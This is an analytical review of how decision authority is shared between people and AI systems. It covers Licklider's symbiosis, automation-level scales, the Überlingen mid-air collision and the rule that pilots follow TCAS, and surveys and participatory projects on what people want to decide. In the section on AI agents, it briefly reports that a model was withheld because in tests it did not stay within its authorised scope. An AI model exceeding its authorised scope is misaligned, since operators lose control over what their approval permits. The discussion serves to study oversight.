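In the formal models of delegation, a human and an AI pass single decisions back and forth. People who use the same system for years may work with it more closely. A lung specialist may start to read scans differently because of what his AI tends to flag, while the hospital retrains the AI on his corrections. In symbiotic teaming, the human and the AI depend on each other's contributions and adapt to each other over time. This makes it harder to say who decided, because each has influenced the other's judgment.

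### Licklider's division of labour

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect cannot eat without the tree. He hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other as closely.

In 1957, J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of how he spent his working time. About 85 percent of what he regarded as thinking time went on preparing to think, mostly by finding information and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common measure, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was the only subject, which he admitted was a poor sample, but the record suggested which steps a computer could take over.

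| People | Computers |
|---|---|
| Set the goals and supply the motivation | Turn hypotheses into models and test them against data |
| Ask questions and form hypotheses | Answer questions, run simulations and plot graphs |
| Define the criteria and judge the results | Make elementary evaluations of proposed actions when the statistics allow it |
| Deal with very unlikely situations | Do the routine work between decisions |
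| Fill the gaps when the computer has no suitable routine | Diagnose and match patterns, in a secondary role |

The last entry for computers is now the most outdated, since AI systems sometimes beat professionals at diagnosis. Licklider would not have been very surprised, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. He thought the partnership could last 10 years or 500, and he assigned goal-setting to people "at least in the early years".

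His division of labour was therefore a forecast of who would be good at what, which is no reason for people to keep a step once a machine does it better. He was also thinking mainly of scientists and commanders who would use the computer for their own purposes. A patient's claim to set the goal of her treatment does not depend on whether she can do so better than a computer.

### Tool, teammate or partner

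Designers have since disagreed about how much initiative an AI should have. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants it to remain a tool. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of military AI by a committee of American experts, he fears that the word "teammate" will mislead and disappoint users. He prefers terms such as "supertool", which show that the system serves human goals.

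Shneiderman wants powerful tools that people still control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of six decades of proposals for how people and computers should work together, explains that he treats automation and human control as separate scales, so a system can score highly on both. A modern digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically, yet the photographer controls the picture. The camera is a favourable example because a photographer can see the result at once and take another picture, whereas a surgeon cannot redo an automated cut.

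The National Academies' committee defends the idea of AI as a teammate. It defines a team as members with different roles who depend on one another to reach a common goal. A soldier's helmet and map aren't teammates, however much he relies on them. A search dog can be one, and so could an AI that acts with some independence and backs up the other members. The committee acknowledged that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of this standard.

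Tong describes a third design, in which people shape the AI's abilities and goals while the AI changes how people decide. In one testbed, people and AI agents build something together in the game Minecraft. In a debriefing afterward, a program helps them discuss why the agents acted as they did. The aim is for each side to predict the other better next time.

Researchers use all these terms loosely, so the table shows how authority would typically work under each design.

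| | Tool under supervision | Teammate | Partner in mutual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | The human | The human sets the main goal, and the AI may choose steps towards it | The human at first, but both influence how the goals change |
| Who may act first | The human, by giving a command | Either, within an agreed role | Either, and the AI may act on what it expects the human to want |
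| Who can stop the work | The human | The human in charge, and the AI if its role includes raising an alarm | Formally the human, though stopping becomes harder as dependence grows |

The last cell is the most worrying. Tong cites 2021 work by Fügener and colleagues suggesting that people who work with an AI can lose, without noticing, the knowledge that only they had. That knowledge makes an override worthwhile. After three years, the lung specialist could still have formal authority over every biopsy order but know little that would help him correct the AI.

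Tong also hopes that closer integration will help with people's poor judgment about when to trust an AI's advice. If the AI became part of the user's "extended self", its suggestions would feel like her own intuitions, and she would no longer have to decide whether to trust an outsider. But a doctor who can't tell the AI's suggestion from his own hunch can't reject it when it is wrong. The hybrid confirmation tree did better than ordinary advice by keeping the human's and the AI's judgments separate. Tong calls for long-term studies of the extended-self idea, which is still a hypothesis.

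### Ten levels of automation

The words "tool" and "teammate" are too vague for an engineer deciding what happens when a person presses a button or fails to. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 while studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces it in roughly this form.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
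|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished decision | Everything before that |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choosing |
| 3 | Also suggests one option | Choosing, with no need to follow the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Doing it or not |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | Approving |
| 6 | Selects an action and gives the human plenty of time to stop it | Stopping it |
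| 7 | Does the whole job and reports what it did | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report | Whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Also decides whether to do the job at all | Nothing certain |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the human does nothing. Suppose an AI proposes to stop the benefits of 100 families and is wrong about 10 of them. A caseworker has time to check only 30 cases and catches the 3 mistakes among them. At level 5, 27 families rightly lose their benefits, and the other 70 cases wait for approval. At level 6, the 70 unchecked proposals also take effect, so 7 families lose money they are entitled to.

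If the AI instead proposes granting benefits, with the same error rate, level 5 leaves 63 entitled families waiting, while level 6 pays them all but also overpays 7 others. An agency that cares about the families would probably choose level 5 for refusals and level 6 for grants. The scale alone wouldn't show the agency this, because the only person it includes is the operator.

Tsamados and colleagues list other weaknesses. The scale comes with no guidance on which level to choose, critics object that it treats people and machines as interchangeable, and Sheridan himself later described it as a rudimentary way to think about the subject. The National Academies report that other researchers defend the scale, arguing that designers must choose how to share control and that the scale helps them see what they have chosen.

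A single level of automation can also be too crude for a whole decision. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the lung case, automation could be high for the analysis and low for the choice. Research supports separating the stages. The National Academies conclude that automation causes the fewest problems when it helps people understand a situation. When a system handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, people are most likely to lose track of what is happening and to suffer when the system fails.

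### Authority that shifts

The right level of automation can change within minutes. A pilot who has nothing else to do can approve each action, but in an emergency he may have no time to read the requests. Engineers distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system changes the level, from adaptable automation, in which the operator does. A 2021 review by Calhoun, cited by the National Academies, found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and a lighter workload, and that people preferred it, though there were few studies. Operators who change the level themselves can prepare for the change, but they may be too busy to make it when they most need help.

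Risk is another common basis for shifting authority. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI decide alone on low-risk tasks such as data entry. On medium-risk tasks such as content moderation, it could propose decisions under human supervision. On high-risk tasks such as robotic surgery, it should only support the human who decides.

Their rule makes sense when there is time to think, but short deadlines can reverse it. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Few risks are higher, yet the system acts without the pilot's approval. The National Academies report that it has saved several lives, although it may also make pilots complacent.

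Such a system should wait until the last moment, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a pilot reacts soon enough in only 80 percent of emergencies, but picks the right manoeuvre 98 percent of the time when he does. The automatic system is right 95 percent of the time.

| Who acts | Chance of avoiding the crash |
|---|---|
| Pilot only | 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% |
| System only | 95% |
| Pilot, then the system if he has not reacted | 0.784 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 97.4% |

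If the pilot relaxed because of the system and reacted in time in only half of the emergencies, the two together would still succeed 96.5 percent of the time. This advantage depends on the system being as accurate at the last moment as it would have been earlier.

Reversibility matters for the same reason. If nobody knows whether a family is entitled to benefits, the agency can keep paying until a caseworker reviews the case, because an overpayment is easier to reverse than an eviction. A system that has reached the limits of its authority can stop and ask when a pause is safe, but in an aircraft, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

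Operators can also grant authority in advance. With a "playbook", they choose a prepared behaviour, or "play", and the system works out the details within that play's limits. Studies of people controlling several drones found that playbooks reduced their workload, even in unpredictable conditions.

### Does depending on each other mean equal authority?

Tong calls the partnership that Licklider imagined "co-equal". Licklider did compare the partnership to thinking with a colleague, but he also had people set the goals, define the criteria and judge the computer's contributions. He illustrated symbiosis with a fig tree and an insect that need each other equally, which does not imply that they have equal authority.

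Members of a team can depend on each other without sharing every decision. A surgeon cannot operate without an anaesthetist, who may halt the operation if the patient's blood pressure collapses but has no say in which organ to remove. The National Academies' committee rejects the assumption that team members must be equal in abilities, responsibilities or authority. It reports that researchers generally agree that a human should be in charge, partly because people are legally and morally responsible for what they do, and partly because they work better when closely involved.

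Tsamados and colleagues are a harder test for this view because they think supervision is failing. They point to the US Army's Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. The Army found that the system's operators commonly lost track of what was in the air. Large general-purpose models are even harder to supervise because they work faster than people can follow and behave in ways that are difficult to predict. Tsamados and colleagues would replace "negative control", in which a human steps in when something goes wrong, with "positive control", in which the human contributes to the work throughout. The human and the AI would need a shared picture of the task, good communication, commitments each can rely on, and habits built through practice.

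Even symbiotic teams do not share authority equally. Tsamados and colleagues note that some decisions require a morally accountable party, which an AI system cannot be. They also hold that operators should bear less responsibility for a system as they lose the ability to control it. If so, a doctor who cannot realistically check 40 estimates before lunch should not take all the blame for a wrong one, and the hospital or the developer should take more.

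Tsamados and colleagues' case for human-AI teaming is largely untested, and they call the benefits of teaming for human control a hypothesis. They cite O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 experiments, most of which took place in laboratories and used simulations or computer games.

However, mutual dependence does give power to the company that supplies the AI. If a hospital could no longer run its lung clinic without a particular AI, the company could raise the price or change the model, and the hospital would have to accept it. The company would then have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

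### The collision over Überlingen

In one well-documented case, people followed a human when they should have followed a machine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 60 passengers and 9 crew was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with 2 pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing courses, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

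Each aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft independently of the ground. If a collision threatens, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory" telling the crew to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives the sequence of events to the nearest second.

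| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not notice |
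| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the system's instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned the descent again, but nobody in the cockpit mentioned that the system might have priority. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

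The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the planes collided. It would probably have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart.

| | Tupolev follows the controller | Tupolev follows TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing stays level | Tupolev passes below | Tupolev passes above |
| Boeing follows TCAS | Both descend and collide | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends |

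The aircraft collided because their crews followed different sources of authority, either of which might have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. Each crew therefore needed to know which source the other would follow, and choosing the one that seemed more reliable at the time would not have been enough.

A controller usually has far more information than TCAS about the traffic in his area, but that night the Zurich controller had less about the two aircraft that were about to collide. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice the company had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his display, and nobody had made sure that he knew. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through because the telephone link was down. The Zurich controller even told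 the Tupolev's crew to look for the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left.

### A priority that people chose in advance

The rules before the accident already favoured TCAS over the controller, but not clearly enough. In August 2002, ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sent governments a letter quoting its 1997 training objectives, under which pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. Another rule barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a manoeuvre in response to an advisory. That safeguard depended on a radio message, and the Boeing's message went unnoticed. The BFU concluded that the international and national rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, and counted this among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich.

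ICAO then tightened the rules, but Überlingen was not the only reason. As ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains, its review followed a report on a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, in which passengers and crew were injured. There too, a controller's instruction had conflicted with an advisory, and a crew had manoeuvred in the wrong direction. The main changes came within 17 months of the German accident:

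- In August 2002, ICAO asked governments to take urgent action to make sure that pilots followed advisories and never manoeuvred against them, even if a controller told them to.
- In October 2002, the BFU recommended making this an international requirement.
- In March 2003, ICAO's Council required airlines to put instructions and training for the system in their operations manuals, with effect from November.
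- During 2003, ICAO also strengthened its procedures for pilots.

The advisory takes priority over the controller only within narrow limits. Under the ICAO procedures, pilots must leave their path no more than the advisory requires, tell the controller when it prevents them from following instructions, and return to those instructions once the danger has passed. The European rule, which *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* quotes, lets the advisory override only the vertical part of a controller's instruction. Pilots may refuse to follow the advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft. Under the rules of CAAM, Malaysia's aviation regulator, stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take priority over TCAS.

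On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an advisory is at about level 4, because the computer selects an action and the pilot can choose whether to carry it out. The new rules, the most important reform after Überlingen, changed the pilot's duty but left the technology at that level, so a scale that describes only what a machine can do would not show the change.

Governments and ICAO's Council had time to read accident reports and consult one another before deciding what pilots should do when they have half a minute to act. They gave TCAS priority because they had concluded that following it consistently would save lives, so it would make little sense to say that TCAS ruled over the crew.

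The passengers had no part in the decisions made in those last 50 seconds. They had as much at stake as the crew, but they knew nothing of the conflicting instructions, so asking them to vote would have made no sense. Their exclusion is easier to defend than a patient's would be, because everyone on board wanted the same thing. The only open question was how to avoid the other aircraft, and that was for whoever had the best information to decide. If the choice had involved a conflict of values, such as how much safety to give up for cheaper fares, the passengers would have had a claim to be heard before anyone wrote the rule.

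### AI agents and their limits

AI agents can now work for hours on tasks that involve thousands of small choices, so the people in charge have to set most of the limits beforehand, as the aviation authorities did. The companies that build the agents still leave the first of Licklider's steps, setting goals, to people. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but said that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported the same month that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

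In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, so leading it does not mean having the final say. The estimate is rough because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

People who set the priorities may have less control than they appear to if agents choose the experiments and summarise the results. A better test of who has authority would be how often people reject an agent's plan and whether they can still find its mistakes without another agent's help.

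Granting an agent authority also assumes that it will stay within the limits set for it. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An operator who sets such a model to level 5 can't be sure it will stay at that level. This failure is worse than a wrong answer because the operator's approval no longer controls what happens. In this case, people at OpenAI used their power to withhold the model from the public, which no setting on the model could replace.

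Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people's decisions. In versions of its Model Spec from late 2025, OpenAI tells its models to act within an agreed scope, which covers the intermediate goals they may pursue, the side effects they may cause and when they must stop and ask. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should usually give more weight to her autonomy than to protecting her, which is in line with Mill's view. GPT-6.1 Astra's tests suggest, though, that a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

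These rules protect the woman with the nodule best when she uses the AI herself. If she tells it that she has decided to wait, it should mention the risk of a late diagnosis and then help her plan the follow-up scans. If her doctor is the user and asks for a letter persuading her to have the biopsy, respect for the user's wishes favours the doctor. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider harm to people outside the conversation, which gives it a reason to include the option of waiting in the letter. But the patient may never see what the doctor asked for, so she might be unable to object.

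## What people want to decide for themselves

Telling an AI to respect people's decisions only helps if designers know which decisions people want to make themselves. In most research on this, participants imagine using an AI. Much less of it covers how people would feel if an AI helped make a decision about them, as in the case of the family on benefits.

### What users would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, from finding recipes to coping with emotional distress. Each person saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area and rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), assuming it could do the whole task.

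| Area of life | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Most answers divided the task between the person and the AI. Across the nine areas, 15 percent gave the AI the entire task and 16 percent gave it none. People were more divided in some areas. In personal finance, for example, 17 percent would hand over everything and 19 percent nothing.

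Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more delegation. People also delegated more if they had already used AI for the task, expected to save money or were happy for the AI to take the lead. They delegated somewhat less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling, and a more accurate AI would not remove that worry.

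Surprisingly, people's stakes did not significantly predict their answers once the model included other factors, such as trust and the area of life. Wheeler and colleagues measured stakes by asking how much each task affected a person's long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. But if people trust AI less when they have more to lose, the effect of stakes would appear in the model as an effect of trust.

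Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over the important choices. Some written answers fit this well, such as one from a person who wanted an AI to find a suitable appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". But people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8 percent of the 2,156 usable answers. Far more often, they asked the AI to carry out the task (48 percent) or help with it (66 percent), and some asked for both.

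The 8.8 percent is probably too low, because people who ask for suggestions presumably expect to choose among them. But people who wanted no AI never saw this question. The survey is good evidence that users want to stay involved, but weaker evidence that they insist on the final say.

Workers appear to want something similar. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025), as described by Wheeler and colleagues, examined 844 tasks from 104 American occupations. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. An expert can say whether a task needs a human, but a worker may want to keep doing it because she enjoys it, so this difference doesn't mean that the workers had misjudged the technology.

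### People whom the decision is about

A user who dislikes an AI can usually stop using it, but a homeowner can't opt out when the city uses one to investigate whether they broke its rental rules. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies people in this position. Its example is a system that Amsterdam had planned, but not introduced, to help officials investigate reports of illegal holiday rentals.

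They first interviewed 21 people who rented out property to tourists. Most were optimistic about using AI, and 13 mentioned its ability to process data. Eight expected civil servants to correct its errors. Several also wanted somebody they could argue with. One said that with a human official, "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue".

Yurrita and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 223 people. In one version of the story, the AI assessed a reported home and its result triggered a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged the home and a civil servant decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the owner) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles), and then the fairness of the process.

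Involving a civil servant raised ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence, and raised perceived fairness by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. Perceived ability and integrity each predicted fairness, but benevolence did not add significantly to the prediction. The average benevolence rating was slightly negative even with a civil servant involved. People apparently thought the process was fairer mainly because a human made it seem more competent and principled.

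That belief about competence could be wrong. In many experiments, people with the final say fail to improve on a more accurate AI. If the civil servant corrected few of the AI's mistakes, or introduced new ones, the process would seem fairer than it was.

The human's role also matters. Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a human only supervised the AI, and neither found that this made the process seem fairer than full automation. In the rental experiment, the civil servant made the decision, which may explain why its result was different. The experiment had no version without AI, so it can't show whether people would have preferred a human alone. Participants also rated integrity higher if they agreed with the city's rental policy, so a low fairness score may partly reflect dislike of the policy.

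### Moral decisions by machines

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports an earlier and more negative finding. In most of its nine studies, people rated how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make a decision about somebody else's life, so they were onlookers rather than users or people affected by the decision. The table gives average ratings from three of the studies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

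| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to launch a missile at a terrorist | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People objected to the machine even when the surgery succeeded, so they were not just reacting to bad results. Bigman and Gray think this is partly because people believe machines cannot fully think or feel. Yet when they gave the medical machine an expressive voice and had it claim to have emotions, people found it barely more acceptable.

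People preferred to give the machine a smaller role. Asked who should decide about the child's surgery, 4 out of 100 people chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor and 64 chose the doctor with the machine's advice. But people can also resist a machine's advice. Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 participants for *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. They concluded that people expect such advisors to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person for a greater total benefit, and distrust utilitarian advisors.

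*Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*, a commentary on later research by Laakasuo, reports that people may find it more acceptable for a robot than for a human to disobey in the name of a patient's autonomy, but it questions whether the finding is reliable. If the finding holds up, people may object less to a machine when it defends a choice that belongs to the patient.

### When the machine is more accurate

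Most people in these studies didn't know how good the machine was. In their last study, Bigman and Gray told 201 people the success rates and asked whether the doctor or the machine should decide about the surgery. Only 7 percent chose the machine when both had a success rate of 75 percent, but 72 percent chose it when its rate was 95 percent and the doctor's was still 75 percent.

So a large advantage in accuracy changed most people's minds. The other 28 percent chose a doctor who would fail five times as often, in a fictional case where a child would suffer the consequences.

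This time the participants could not choose a doctor advised by the machine, the most popular option in the earlier study. Suppose that the success rates measure how often the doctor and the machine each make the right decision, that their errors are independent, and that the doctor responds to advice as people did on average in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. The advised doctor would then be right only about 82 percent of the time, though the participants might have expected at least 95 percent. A better test of how much people value a doctor's final say would be to ask whether they still want it when the advised doctor is right 82 percent of the time and the machine alone is right 95 percent of the time.

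Accuracy also matters less when people cannot compare the machine with a human. Bigman and Gray found that the machine's greater expertise made it more acceptable only when the advantage was especially obvious, as in a direct choice between the two. A patient who hears that the hospital's AI is "highly accurate" may therefore react differently from one who sees its record next to her doctor's.

Wheeler and colleagues cite conflicting findings on how willing people are to rely on algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperformed humans. Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's. The task may partly explain the conflict, since people rely on algorithms less when they regard a question as subjective.

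Whether people accept an AI's judgment also depends on what it concludes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants received an AI's verdicts on whether someone was deceptive or truthful. When the less accurate AI gave a verdict with high confidence, their ratings differed from it by an average of 39.5 points if the verdict was "deceptive" and 22.6 if it was "truthful". With the more accurate AI, the differences fell to 26.4 and 15.1, so people followed it more closely but still resisted accusations more. That was reasonable if they thought falsely accusing someone was worse than missing a lie.

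Keswani and colleagues varied the stakes in a survey that asked what people would want from an AI that helps to allocate kidneys or drive a car. Most called accuracy essential. About half said it was essential or very desirable that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and more people wanted this when the stakes were high. Given two equally accurate AIs that they could understand, people preferred one with human-like reasoning that they couldn't change over one with unfamiliar reasoning that they could change.

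These answers come from people imagining themselves as users. A patient waiting for a kidney might care more about whether the AI treats her case fairly than about whether it reasons like her surgeon.

### How experience and wording change the answers

Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, asked 296 people whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, including criminal sentencing and choosing advertisements. People favoured computers more for decisions that they already knew computers could make. No measure of personality or politics consistently predicted their preferences.

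To test whether exposure causes acceptance, Kramer and colleagues had 177 people read an article about kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but unsuitable donors swap donors. Afterwards, participants' answers had moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Their views on other topics moved much less, so answering the same questions twice is unlikely to explain the whole change. But an article that only mentioned that computers could do the job also had an effect.

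In another study, participants imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers already coordinated kidney exchanges. They moved 0.78 points towards computers. When the authority added that there was not enough data to tell whether computers did better than humans, they instead moved 0.29 points towards humans. The change makes sense if people had taken the use of computers as a sign that computers worked.

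Kramer and colleagues also told some participants that humans could override the computer and others that they could not. This made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the 64 people who wanted the doctor to decide with the machine's advice. The results may differ because of how the researchers asked. Bigman and Gray's participants saw the options together, while each of Kramer's learned about only one. Yurrita and colleagues describe a similar result by Nagtegaal, in which participants preferred combining humans and algorithms on complex tasks only when they compared the options directly.

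People who say they want the final decision may mean it and still mostly agree with the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), merely being able to consult an AI nearly eliminated participants' willingness to leave a question unanswered. AI advice also made them much more confident, whether or not money was at stake.

### What a majority preference can justify

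The participants are a narrow group. Most came from online survey platforms and lived in rich countries, and 62 percent of those in Wheeler's survey had a positive attitude to AI. Nearly all the participants judged imaginary cases. The landlords whom Yurrita and colleagues interviewed came closest to being affected people, but the system they discussed had not been put into use.

Even surveys with better samples could not show that people have a right to what they prefer. If 72 percent of patients would let a more accurate AI decide about a biopsy, the woman with the nodule could still refuse one, because her control over her own body does not depend on what other patients would choose. A majority that dislikes machines also could not forbid her to follow the AI's advice. If her right depended on public opinion, it might weaken as people got used to AI, even though her reasons for wanting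 to decide had not changed.

Preferences matter more in collective decisions, such as whether a benefits agency should use a risk score, because the people affected should have a say. But a survey gives them no power over the agency, and many respondents will never claim benefits. Respondents also answer without hearing the arguments for and against the score or questioning the people who built it.

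An agency can learn more from the reasons people give than from the size of the majority. If claimants want a caseworker because they expect her to catch the AI's mistakes, the agency should measure whether she does. If they want someone to listen to their side, neither a more accurate AI nor a caseworker with no time to hear them will meet that need.

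## How affected people can hold real power over a decision

Before a caseworker hears a family's side, someone has chosen what the risk score predicts and how many false alarms are acceptable. Affected people can help make those choices before anyone uses the system. They can also refuse it or demand a human review when the decision is made, and challenge the result afterwards.

### Building an allocation rule together

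The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops with organisations such as food pantries and shelters. On a busy day, each of its dispatchers had to place more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) invited staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations to design a rule for software that would recommend where each donation should go.

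Each of the 23 participants first made 40 to 50 choices between two imaginary recipients. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave each factor. Participants could also write a rule themselves by assigning points to the factors, and pick whichever version represented them better.

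Suppose one participant's model adds 3 points for every 10 percentage points of poverty and subtracts 1 for every 10 minutes of driving. A pantry 50 minutes away, in an area with 40 percent poverty, scores 12 − 5 = 7. A school 10 minutes away, in an area with 20 percent poverty, scores 6 − 1 = 5, so the pantry comes first. If a volunteer's model added only 1 point per 10 percentage points of poverty and subtracted the same amount for driving, the pantry would score −1 and the school 1, so the school would come first.

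For every new donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With three recipients, first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. In this example, three models rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the school last, while two models rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry last.

| Recipient | Points from the three models | Points from the two models | Total |
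|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Shelter | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| School | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The shelter gets the food. If the school were closed that day, the pantry would beat the shelter 3 to 2, although no model had ranked the school first. Both results are defensible because the pantry is most people's first choice and the shelter is nobody's last. But whoever draws up the list can sway the result, as with the treatment options in the lung case.

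Lee and colleagues report that designing the rule together made the process fairer and improved the distribution of the food. It also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions. But the participants did not get the final say, because the software shows its ranking to a dispatcher, who makes the match.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know where the food comes from and that, for privacy reasons, the charity did not have their contact details. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them as trustees. A trustee may know that a family is hungry but not that it can't collect food on weekdays.

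Even so, the project gave its participants more influence than most. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues that collecting individual preferences can even hold back social justice. Its example is the assignment of pupils to schools, where ranking the available schools doesn't give families any more good ones to choose from.

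Another method gives participants a budget instead of a ranking. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), residents help set the parameters of a rule that funds local projects, and then receive a "voting receipt" that shows how the rule spent their share. The underlying method protects minorities better than a simple majority vote. If 100 residents share 10,000 euros equally, 20 of them can fund a 2,000-euro project that the other 80 don't care about.

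### Principles from a thousand people

A chatbot affects far more people than a food charity does, and its developers can't interview them all. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements through Polis, an online platform, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

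Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and the project favoured statements with support in every group. One way to measure cross-group support for a statement is to multiply together the shares of each group that agree with it.

| Statement | Support in A | Support in B | Overall support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.285 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

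A simple vote count favours X, and the product favours Y. The product protects a small group more, but it also makes it hard to adopt a principle that a small group needs and the majority dislikes.

The researchers turned the popular statements into principles and trained a model on them. The public's principles overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. This model showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. But it was a research model, and the company remained free to ignore the public's list. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

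Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that when AI is used to collect and combine people's opinions, the results should guide decisions, not bind them. In their view, a public has no single, pre-existing will to measure. Each method of collecting and combining opinions produces a different result, and people often change their minds when they see what others think. This is a good reason not to let an AI's summary of public opinion settle a policy. It is a weaker reason to deny people a binding vote, because voters can know beforehand how officials will count their votes.

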